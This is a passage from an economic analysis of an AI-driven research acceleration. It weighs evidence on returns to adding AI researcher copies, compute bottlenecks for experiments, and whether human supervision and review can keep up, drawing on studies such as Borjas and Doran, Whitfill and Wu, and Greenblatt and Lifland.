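How long a round takes depends on the field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science, where researchers can rely on reasoning and simulation, more than particle physics or drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments.

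### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. This is useful evidence on crowding because they were already trained and were better than the average American mathematician, so slow training and weak recruits can't explain the effects of their arrival.

*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) uses the two countries' different specialities to study how an influx of Soviet mathematicians affected Americans' output. The Soviet government had restricted contact with foreign scientists for decades, and mathematics had developed separately in each country. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics. Hardly anybody expected the Soviet Union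 to collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind. After the collapse, Americans who worked on integral equations had many new competitors, while American statisticians had almost none. If the first group's output fell relative to the second's, the newcomers are the likely reason.

The data cover 29,392 mathematicians who worked mainly in the United States before 1990. About 1,050 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. That is an increase of only 1.1 per cent, but the figure understates the change because the émigrés worked in a limited range of fields and published an average of 20 more papers each than the Americans did between 1992 and 2008.

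The American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive. They were less likely to write an exceptionally successful paper, and the weaker mathematicians among them were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the lost American ones. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés had greatly increased the size of the "mathematics pie".

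A shortage of university posts explains part of this. A survey by the American Mathematical Society found that people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13 per cent of newly hired faculty in 1991–92. In 1991, 12 per cent of new American doctorates in mathematics were unemployed, a level the society had never seen. Journal space was also limited, and even mathematicians in countries that received few émigrés faced new competition for it, because mathematicians who had stayed in the former Soviet Union could now publish abroad more easily. Borjas and Doran compared countries and concluded that both kinds of competition mattered.

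Much of the American loss was a transfer of jobs and journal space to Soviet mathematicians. A department that hired an émigré instead of an American still had one mathematician doing research, and probably a better one. If a journal with a fixed number of pages printed a Soviet paper instead of an American one, the number of published papers stayed the same, however many theorems people had proved. Mathematics lost knowledge only if the displaced people did less research or the rejected results never reached anyone who could use them. The study can't show what the people who stopped publishing would have discovered.

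Paper counts may also miss some of the gains. The share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Even the share that went to Soviet papers from before the collapse was about 40 per cent higher than the earlier trend predicted. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet visitor introduced him to relevant work. The visitor could help because he knew things the Americans didn't, whereas an extra copy of a model starts with the same knowledge as the others.

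The two limits that Borjas and Doran identified, university posts and journal pages, would matter much less inside an AI laboratory, because AI copies don't need posts and a company can use a discovery without publishing it. The copies would still compete for experimental compute. Flat total output in a field with fixed posts and pages is no reason to expect λ for copies to be close to zero.

### How large is λ?

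Even modest differences in λ matter a lot in a large surge. The last column of this table compares the value of adding one researcher after a hundredfold increase with the value of adding one before it.

| λ | Progress with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Value of one more researcher at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100% |
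| 0.75 | 5.6 times | 32 times | 178 times | 32% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times | 10% |
| 0.3 | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times | 4% |

These speeds apply at the start of the surge, before ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and φ (the exponent for existing knowledge) is −1, a hundredfold surge at first makes progress ten times as fast as before, but only five times as fast once knowledge has doubled.

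Economists can't easily work out λ from history. When the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, the formula implies that in the long run

growth rate of knowledge = λ × growth rate of researchers ÷ (1 − φ).

If the number of researchers grows by 4 per cent a year and knowledge grows by 2 per cent, then λ ÷ (1 − φ) must be one half. A λ of 1 with a φ of −1, a λ of 0.5 with a φ of 0, and a λ of 0.25 with a φ of 0.5 all fit equally well. A hundredfold surge in researchers would make progress 100 times as fast in the first case, 10 times in the second and about 3 times in the third. A sudden surge could in principle distinguish between these cases, but the NIH doubling added too few researchers to do so.

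Many models therefore rely on a value of λ chosen by judgement. One critic of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a paper that forecasts the effects of automating AI research, saw no justification for its estimate of the returns to parallel labour. The critic worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

The choice of λ matters for predictions of very fast progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Progress ten times as fast would take about 22 times as much research effort if λ is 0.75, 100 times as much if it is 0.5 and more than 2,000 times as much if it is 0.3. Even 2,000 times may be possible, since the same paper estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans.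 But a λ that holds when research effort doubles may not hold when it grows 2,000-fold.

### Why a fixed λ must eventually fail

Trammell's objection that the formula allows any rate of progress applies to every fixed λ above zero. A year has 52,560 ten-minute periods, so if λ is 0.5, the formula implies that 2.8 billion (52,560 squared) times as many engineers could do a year's research in ten minutes. Yet the engineers in his factory example would still have to install and test one set of improvements before designing the next.

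Researchers have to use earlier results to decide what to try next, because there are too many possible experiments to run them all at once. Trammell imagines a model with 10 trillion weights, each of which can take only two values. There are 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models of this kind. With today's technology, the storage needed to hold them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

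He therefore treats the tools that set the parallelisation ceiling as a second input to research, which he calls parallelisation technology. One example is an accurate simulator of a production line, which would let engineers test many changes at the same time. Another is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. In his model,

effective research effort = the smaller of (research inputs, what parallelisation technology can use).

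If a laboratory's tools can support at most 10,000 copies, going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 increases its effective effort tenfold, but going on to 100,000 adds nothing until the tools improve.

How fast research progresses after AI takes it over depends on how quickly this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as effective research inputs, it never limits progress, and the standard models are right. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress keeps accelerating, but less sharply than those models predict. In Trammell's third case, the ceiling rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

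*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a related result by considering how long each cycle of the feedback loop between better AI and faster research takes. It finds that progress can't approach infinity within a finite time unless the cycle time rapidly shrinks towards zero. If every cycle included a week-long test that nobody could shorten, progress could still become very fast, but it would remain finite at any given time.

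Trammell believes that parallelisation technology has usually improved quickly enough that a shortage of researchers mattered more than the ceiling. If he is right, we can learn little from historical data about how high the ceiling is, because the data describe research below it.

A field can probably use many more copies than people, because copies share so much background material. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field could use 10,000 people or 10 million copies. If it starts with 100,000 copies and the number grows tenfold each year, it reaches that limit after two years. If better tools raise the limit threefold each year, it takes nearly four years. After that, the useful workforce grows threefold a year instead of tenfold, which is still far faster than any human profession has grown.

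This argument shows that a ceiling must exist, but not that an AI laboratory would reach it soon. Trammell himself says that parallelisation limits won't necessarily delay an intelligence explosion.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much progress an AI company would lose if its researchers were fewer, slower and less able. They use the answer to estimate how much it would gain if its researchers were more numerous, faster and more able. They compare three imaginary companies.

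| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | None above today's median at a leading laboratory | The usual mixture | All world-class |
| Total computing power, in years of use of one H100 chip | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI copies that work 50 times as fast as people, so each does 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. The chips don't run faster, so total computing power stays the same.

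Greenblatt first compares NormalCorp with SlowCorp, which has a fifth as many staff, gives them a fiftieth of the time, and lacks the best people. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. AutomatedCorp's staff also have 50 times as much time as NormalCorp's and are better, but their number grows by a factor of 50 instead of 5. He concludes that AutomatedCorp should progress at least roughly ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

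The comparison already allows for λ to fall as staff numbers grow. Greenblatt and Lifland point out that the change between 800 and 4,000 people has about the same effect as the change between 4,000 and 200,000 if λ is 0.7 over the first range and 0.3 over the second, since 5^0.7 ≈ 3.1 and 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2. They don't derive these exponents from data.

Most of the claimed gain therefore comes from speed and ability. If the effects multiply, the additional staff make progress 3.2 times as fast, and faster and better work must account for the remaining factor of about 6 needed to reach 20. Counting only hours of work would miss this. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much labour as NormalCorp, but if all of it came from more people at today's speed and ability, progress would be only about 10 times as fast with a λ of 0.3.

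Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why AutomatedCorp might gain less from faster and better staff than SlowCorp loses from slower and worse ones. Working for only a week may be unusually inefficient for humans, because they need time to get started and to switch between tasks. Going from a year to 50 years would not bring a similar gain. Research may also depend mainly on a few exceptional people. SlowCorp's loss of these people may then matter more than AutomatedCorp's gain of many more of them.

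Another objection is that companies already balance their spending on staff and computing power, so greatly increasing only one may help little. A farm that loses most of its water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times as much water adds little without more land. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this makes a big difference, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, which would have upset any narrow balance between the two inputs. But companies had those 12 years to develop methods that suited more computing power, and AutomatedCorp's workforce might arrive much faster.

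Greenblatt and Lifland's main reply to the objections is to imagine aliens who have the same computing power as us but are 50 times slower and no more capable than the median researcher. These aliens could use the same objections to argue that reaching our level would achieve little. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that unless we have specific evidence that returns start to diminish at about our level, we should expect the next leap beyond it to be about as large as the aliens' leap to reach it.

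That reply is more persuasive about speed than about headcount, because duplication and coordination are general reasons to expect returns to fall as numbers grow. It also depends on the first guess, that SlowCorp would do very badly. Some of SlowCorp's trouble may come from using methods designed for a company with a year to work. If its staff had always worked in one-week bursts, they would probably have automated more and run their experiments differently. Greenblatt and Lifland also assume that somebody has already solved the problem of copies having similar ideas.

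*TasteVal* (2026) gives some support to their emphasis on ability. It measures research taste, meaning skill at choosing and designing experiments. Better taste produces more progress from the same experimental compute, even without more copies. The paper uses an existing forecasting model in which improvements in taste alone can sometimes make progress keep accelerating. This happened in 51 per cent of simulations with the model's earlier figures, and in 88 per cent when the researchers substituted their own estimate of how quickly taste improves. They had to make assumptions about the parts of taste they didn't measure, so the increase is more informative than the exact percentages.

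### What have experiments with many agents found?

There is no good experimental evidence on λ for AI copies. In July 2026, Trammell wrote that the limit on parallel research had "barely been studied". He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. One candidate is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

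In two days, one agent might cut the training time by 4 per cent, ten agents by 8 per cent and a hundred by 12 per cent. The first tenfold increase in agents would then double the gain and the second would raise it by half, which corresponds to a λ of 0.3 and then 0.18. The gain from adding agents could shrink like this either because they get in each other's way or because the easy improvements run out. To tell which, the researchers could also let one agent work alone for 20 days, the same total agent time as ten agents for two days. If it also achieved 8 per cent, working in parallel would have lost nothing, and the gain would have shrunk because the easy improvements ran out. If it achieved 20 per cent, working in parallel would have lost more than half of the possible gain.

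The experiment would also have to give each agent the same amount of experimental compute. If a hundred agents shared one agent's chips, returns might be low only because the agents spent most of their time waiting for compute.

Recent work comes close to this but does not measure λ. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, has proposed using the speedrun's public records to compare agents' contributions with human progress over time. In July, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR wanted to find the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents, so the estimate concerns spending, not the number of people or agents working at once.

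*GitSwarm* (2026) tested agents that share code and results through a common store, so that later agents can build on earlier work. The agents' results improved on research tasks that lasted several hours, including changes to the design of language models. But the paper warns that improvement alone doesn't show how much the agents gained from earlier discoveries. They might have done as well by starting afresh. To find out, researchers would have to trace which experiments influenced which later decisions, or run the same agents for the same time without the shared store. Chen and colleagues' experiments on undesirable behaviour used five agents on each problem, so they can't show how much fifty would have added.

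The speedrun's history could provide another test without running any new agents. Researchers could take ten past improvements and add each one separately to the original program. If all ten worked on their own, ten teams could have found them at the same time. If most worked only after earlier ones were in place, additional teams would have had to wait.

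## Would experiments run short of computing power?

When a laboratory hires people faster than it can buy equipment, some people have to wait for an instrument. The NIH doubling is poor evidence on how much this slows research, because universities were building new laboratories at the same time. Economists have, however, measured how easily factories substitute between labour and equipment. Oberfield and Raval (2014) estimate this elasticity of substitution at 0.7 for American manufacturing, a figure Tom Davidson discusses in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It means that if wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of equipment, factories increase their equipment per worker by only about 7 per cent. Because the elasticity is below one, workers and machines are complements, like the bakers and ovens in the earlier example.

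The equipment used in AI research is mostly computer chips. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change in training will help, so they train one small model with the change and another without it, compare the two, and repeat the test with larger models if the result looks good. A thousand extra AI researcher copies could write the code for thousands of these tests overnight, but running the tests would still require chips.

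### How much computing power do experiments use?

The estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 covers one company in one year. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) added two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their research spending before selling shares in Hong Kong. Final training runs of released models took 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent if one family of models, Hailuo, is excluded because its training cost is uncertain.

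The remaining 80 or 90 per cent includes making artificial training data and training models that the companies never released, as well as experiments. The figures also measure money, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because chips sit idle while jobs fail or wait for someone to debug them. Copies could recover some of that time without new hardware.

Laboratories are also buying more chips. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to total compute for 2026, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025. Part of any such increase goes to higher chip prices. But the question for a surge is what happens if the number of copies grows a hundredfold while compute for experiments only doubles or triples.

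### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe two inputs with a constant-elasticity function:

F = (0.5 × L^r + 0.5 × E^r)^(1/r)

Here F is research effort, L is research labour (people and copies together) and E is experimental compute. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − r), so a negative r makes the inputs complements and a positive r makes them substitutes. L and E both start at 1 and each has a weight of 0.5, so at the start, 1 per cent more of either adds the same amount of effort.

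The table keeps E at 1 and increases only labour.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | F with 10 times the labour | F with 100 times | F with 10,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| close to 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 3,200 | none |

When r is negative, L^r shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving only the term for experiments, so F has a ceiling of 0.5^(1/r). With an elasticity close to the one for factories, a hundred times the labour makes research effort 3.9 times as large, and no amount of labour can make it six times as large. Diminishing returns to headcount reduce the gain further, since λ applies to F. If λ is 0.5, the hundredfold surge only doubles the rate of progress.

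The ceiling also depends on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company minimises its costs, each input's weight equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute accounts for the other two-thirds, the ceiling at r = −0.4 falls from 5.7 to 2.8.

More compute for experiments raises the limit on what extra labour can achieve. With the original weights, a hundred times the labour and three times the experimental compute give an F of 9.8, far more than unlimited labour could achieve with the original compute.

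### Dividing the chips

The table overstates what the copies could contribute, because it holds experimental compute fixed as their number grows. In practice, copies run on chips that could otherwise be running experiments.

Suppose that 1 per cent of a laboratory's research chips can run copies that do as much work as its entire human staff, and that r is −0.4. If the laboratory moves 20 per cent of its chips from experiments to copies, it has 21 times as much labour and can run 80 per cent as many experiments as before, and F rises to 2.5. If it moves half the chips, F is 2.0. If it moves 90 per cent, F falls to 0.5, so the laboratory achieves half as much as it did without copies. With an elasticity of 2.58, by contrast, the laboratory would do best to give almost all its chips to copies, which would raise F to about 32.

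Formal models often leave out the choice of how to divide compute among its uses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models only how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves that choice to future research.

Laboratories have begun to move chips to inference. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. A rise from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent would hardly affect experiments, but a rise from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent would affect them a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues think that research spending on inference is probably still small compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

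Copies can also free up computing power by making software more efficient. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously achieved several such gains, so the same hardware produces more output. But some of these gains have a low limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, its speed on that chip can at most double.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They first worked out how the elasticity would affect a self-sustaining acceleration if experimental compute stayed fixed and copies could do everything human researchers do.

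If the elasticity is above one, progress accelerates when λ + φ exceeds one, which is the familiar condition. If it equals one, only labour's share of λ counts. With λ at 0.8, φ at 0.5 and equal weights on labour and computing power, the sum falls from 1.3 to 0.9, so progress doesn't accelerate. If the elasticity is below one, extra labour eventually stops mattering, so φ alone must exceed one. But if φ exceeded one, even a human team of constant size would produce accelerating progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

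Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from how companies responded to prices. If the two substitute easily, a company should use much more compute per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages. If they are strict complements, it should keep the ratio the same. The data were 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute per employee rose much faster than the price of compute fell relative to wages, which gave an elasticity of 2.58.

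Whitfill and Wu then tried a second specification, which replaced total research compute with the number of experiments close to the size of the company's main training runs. They did this because companies run experiments partly to find out whether ideas will work in their largest models, and an experiment that was nearly full-sized in 2018 would be tiny today. In practice, the change meant adding training compute as a control. The estimated elasticity became −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more near-frontier experiments.

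An invented example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing halves while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. Measured in compute, the elasticity is about 2.6. Now suppose the company's main model also takes twelve times as much computing as before. A full-sized experiment then costs six times as much, and the company runs half as many per researcher. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is about 0.4. Spending on compute per researcher triples either way, whether we describe the company as buying more compute because it became cheaper or as paying more for experiments it couldn't do without.

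The data can't show which account is right, mainly because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI's final training runs used about a tenth of its research spending that year, while experiments and other work used the rest. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error wouldn't distort Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but it could if the true ratio changed over time.

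The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute causes particular trouble in the second specification because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, it means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Once they control for training compute, only the number of employees can vary. The figure of −0.10 therefore comes from companies with the same training compute not employing fewer people when wages were high relative to chip prices. That is weak evidence about experiments, because a fast-growing company may hire whoever it can get at almost any wage.

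The first estimate is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one, and too close to it to distinguish complements from substitutes with these data. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, the two estimates were 1.49 and −0.77. They also had to guess some wages from job advertisements, and their headcounts include people who don't do research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

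### Is a laboratory like a factory?

Researchers at Epoch AI had no reliable estimate for AI research, so they argued from the rest of the economy. Davidson quotes their reasoning that complementarity is common elsewhere and therefore probably exists between experiments and insight in AI. If the elasticity were 0.7, as in manufacturing, they expected an acceleration driven by software alone to fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold.

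Davidson thinks the factory figure deserves little weight. The studies behind such figures typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to equipment varied by a factor of about two, but a surge of copies could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies eventually redesign their methods to suit the input they have most of. This may take a factory decades. Davidson suggests fast-thinking copies might reorganise AI research in days or weeks, though some new methods would presumably need their own experiments.

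He also finds the implied ceilings too low to believe. Based on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, he considers a ceiling below ten times today's speed implausible and one below thirty times doubtful. Copies could choose more informative experiments, monitor them constantly and stop each one once the answer was clear. They could get more out of methods that need few experiments, such as writing better instructions and tools for an existing model. They could also run smaller experiments, an option with no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

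All of these are ways in which labour makes up for scarce compute, so the formula already allows for them. The disagreement is about how much they could achieve together. At r = −0.4, even unlimited labour choosing and running perfect experiments would give less than six times the present research effort. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If they are right, better staff alone would exceed that limit, without any added copies. But these are guesses, and factory data don't cover workers who become much more capable or much faster.

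Davidson's best guess is that r lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the choice within this range makes little difference early in an acceleration, although with a thousand times the labour the formula gives an F of 10 if r is −0.2 and 32 if r is 0. He estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance of software progress raising effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware.

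### Past growth in computing power

Greenblatt and Lifland observe that the compute used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, which is a serious problem for the simplest version of the bottleneck. Suppose labour and compute were equally important at the start of that period, and labour has since grown a thousandfold. If r were −0.4, compute would now be so plentiful relative to labour that 1 per cent more of it would add only about 0.02 per cent to research effort. Companies would then have little reason to buy more compute, but they have spent more and more on it.

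The counterargument is that laboratories can't run enough experiments near the scale of their largest models. The number they can run is roughly their research compute divided by the compute used in their largest training run. Because both have grown enormously, the number of experiments has not grown much. On this view, companies spend so much on compute because they need more each year just to run the same number of full-sized tests.

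Davidson disputes this argument. He says the number of near-frontier experiments that the world's chips could run has fallen considerably over ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

But that evidence has a weakness, because researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from whatever improvement in AI models the growth in compute doesn't explain. Chan and colleagues point out that compute and algorithmic progress grew together, so some of the apparent software progress may have been possible only because compute was rising. The transformer, the design behind most modern language models, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others that found algorithms for the main stage of training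 improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale.

That difference has two possible explanations. There may be few improvements to find other than large-scale ones, in which case a laboratory with fixed compute would soon run out of useful discoveries. Or researchers may have looked for large-scale improvements because they expected to have more compute every year. A laboratory whose compute had stopped growing would look for other kinds of improvements, and nobody knows how many it would find.

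### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Much of the dispute depends on whether a laboratory can predict the result of a large experiment from a small one. If experiments with a thousandth of the compute are just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, such a one-off gain raises the number of experiments without removing the bottleneck. To remove it, copies would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

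Better algorithms could partly ease a shortage of computing power automatically. If a discovery halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, it also halves the compute needed to test ideas on such a model. If the same discoveries reduce the compute needed to run each copy by the same proportion, labour and experiments grow together and neither limits the other. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is then again that λ + φ exceeds one, even if labour and experiments are strict complements.

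Efficiency gains let a laboratory run more experiments only while the models it tests stay at the same level of ability. If the laboratory uses every gain to build a more capable model, its largest training run needs as much compute as before, and so does a full-sized test. A laboratory that needed more experiments could stop increasing the capability of its main model for a while and use the gains to run more tests, but that would delay some of the progress the copies were supposed to bring.

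Whether experiments would run short of computing power probably depends on the kind of research. Chen and colleagues' agents could test a training method in half an hour on one chip. But a new architecture for the company's largest model may look useless until somebody has trained it on thousands of chips.

### What AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 copies of every employee joined the company, each as skilled as the original and 30 times as fast, providing 900 times the cognitive labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would have additional compute of their own.

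| Researcher | Progress that would normally take | Time needed with the copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years |
| | 10 years | 4 to 5 years |
| | 30 years | 10 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 3 years | about 4 months |
| | 10 years | 3 to 4 years |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year |
| | 10 years | 1 to 2 years |

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time that experiments take to run. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute. They disagreed far more about how much the AI copies could ease this constraint. Estimates of the gain ranged from 5 per cent to tenfold for running experiments at smaller scales, and from 10 per cent to fivefold for designing them better. One researcher doubted that even nearly perfect choices would be much better than those competent people already make. Another warned that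 some techniques fail in small models but work in large ones. For example, training on human feedback may not have improved GPT-2, although it works with GPT-4.

The constant-elasticity formula gives similar results for 900 times the labour if λ is 1. F is about 2 at r = −1, 5 at −0.4, 10 at −0.2 and 30 as r approaches zero. The five researchers' answers cover nearly all of that range, so they don't narrow it down. A low λ with plenty of compute could produce the same speeds.

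These interviews are old for this field, as they took place in March 2024, before coding agents did much work inside the companies. The interviewers also found all five people through their professional networks. The scenario gives the copies their own compute, so they don't compete with experiments for chips. A laboratory that had to take chips from its experiments to run the copies would gain less.

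### Tests that could decide it

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, then comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human teams, so they propose using AI agents as the labour. Their cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling each input separately would show which one a laboratory currently needs more, but very little about the ceiling on research effort. In the formula with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 38 per cent if the elasticity is about 0.71 (r = −0.4), by 41 per cent if it is one and by 47 per cent if it is 2.58. No manager could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, research effort would be 3.9, 10 and 35 times the original, which even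 a rough experiment could distinguish. Experimenters can run this test with AI copies, though not with a human team.

Such a test would need four groups. The first would have one agent and a small allowance of experimental compute. The second would have a hundred agents sharing that allowance, the third one agent with a hundred times the allowance, and the fourth a hundred agents with a hundred times the allowance. Comparing the fourth group with the first would measure λ, like the experiment that Trammell suggests, and comparing the second with the fourth would show how much progress is lost when the agents have to share. If r were −0.4 and λ were 0.5, the fourth group would progress ten times as fast as the first, but the second only twice as fast. The agents' inference compute would have to be counted separately, so that a group couldn't use its experimental compute to think longer.

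A contest such as the NanoGPT speedrun would need little enough computing power for this, but its models are tiny, so the result would not help settle the argument about near-frontier experiments. To help settle it, a laboratory could test the improvements its agents had found in small models at a series of larger sizes. If nearly all of them still worked at a thousand times the original compute, small experiments could replace many large ones. If most of them failed, the laboratory would still need to run large tests, however many copies it had. Only a few companies have enough chips to extend the series to the size of their best models, and they would have to take those chips from other research or from customers.

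## Could human direction and review keep up?

Even a lab with enough chips for every experiment needs someone to decide what its AI copies should work on and whether to believe their results. People do much of that work today, and their number can't grow as fast as the number of copies.

### Supervision in human laboratories

The American life sciences had 0.54 postdocs for every tenured faculty member in 1987 and 0.77 in 1999, according to Freeman and Van Reenen. The ratio changed little during the NIH doubling, so the doubling provides little evidence about what happens when each supervisor suddenly has many more people to direct.

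Comparisons between laboratories provide some evidence on whether human direction could keep up. In 2026, NIH proposed a cap on the number of research grants that one principal investigator can hold. It cited studies in which each additional grant to the same person produced less than the one before, and suggested that some senior scientists can't effectively oversee very large teams. Cobb (2026), in *Washington Update*, cites an NIH estimate that 10.7 per cent of principal investigators hold three or more such grants and 1.2 per cent hold five or more.

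Good Science Project's *Should We Limit the Number of Grants Per Researcher?* objects that these studies show only correlations, and that they count papers and citations instead of discoveries. Strong scientists tend to win more grants, which should make large laboratories look better than they are, so the falling returns are still suggestive. But poor supervision is only one possible cause. A scientist's third grant may pay for their third-best idea, or for work that costs more per paper. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) records that opponents of the cap also questioned whether the number of grants someone holds reflects how well they can oversee them.

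The evidence that surges overload reviewers is clearer. Freeman and Van Reenen report that 86 per cent of successful first-time applicants for R01 and equivalent grants won with their original proposal in 1980, but only 49 per cent did in 2003 and 28 per cent in 2007. The others had to revise and resubmit their proposals, so review panels read many projects at least twice before the NIH funded them. Applicants resubmitted because money had become scarce, whereas copies could overload reviewers by making proposals and results very easy to produce.

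### Two limits on human time

Suppose people must do a share s of the work on a project, measured by the hours it took when people did everything, and copies do the rest a times as fast. The project then goes

1/(s + (1 − s)/a)

times as fast as before. If s is 10 per cent, the project goes 5.3 times as fast when a is 10 and 9.2 times as fast when a is 100. However fast the copies work, it can't go more than 1/s, or ten, times as fast.

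The time people have for review also limits how many results a laboratory can check. If each result needs h hours of human review and people have H hours available, they can check H/h results. For example, if a result takes two hours to check, 500 people who each spend four hours a day on review can check 1,000 results a day. If 10,000 copies each produce one result a day, 9,000 results go unchecked each day, and adding copies only increases the backlog.

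These are two ways of describing the same shortage. If a project used to take 100 hours of human work and now takes ten hours of human review, s is 10 per cent, and the same people can finish ten times as many projects. In the review calculation, the quality of the copies' work also matters. If half of the 1,000 results are useful, the reviewers confirm 500 useful results a day. If only one in twenty is useful, they confirm 50 with the same effort.

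A laboratory can find more reviewers, spend less time on each review, leave some results unchecked or have AI do the checking. One software company recently did all four.

### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before the programmer merges it into the main version. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company's records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

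Developers who adopted AI early had already been much more productive than the rest, so simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed.

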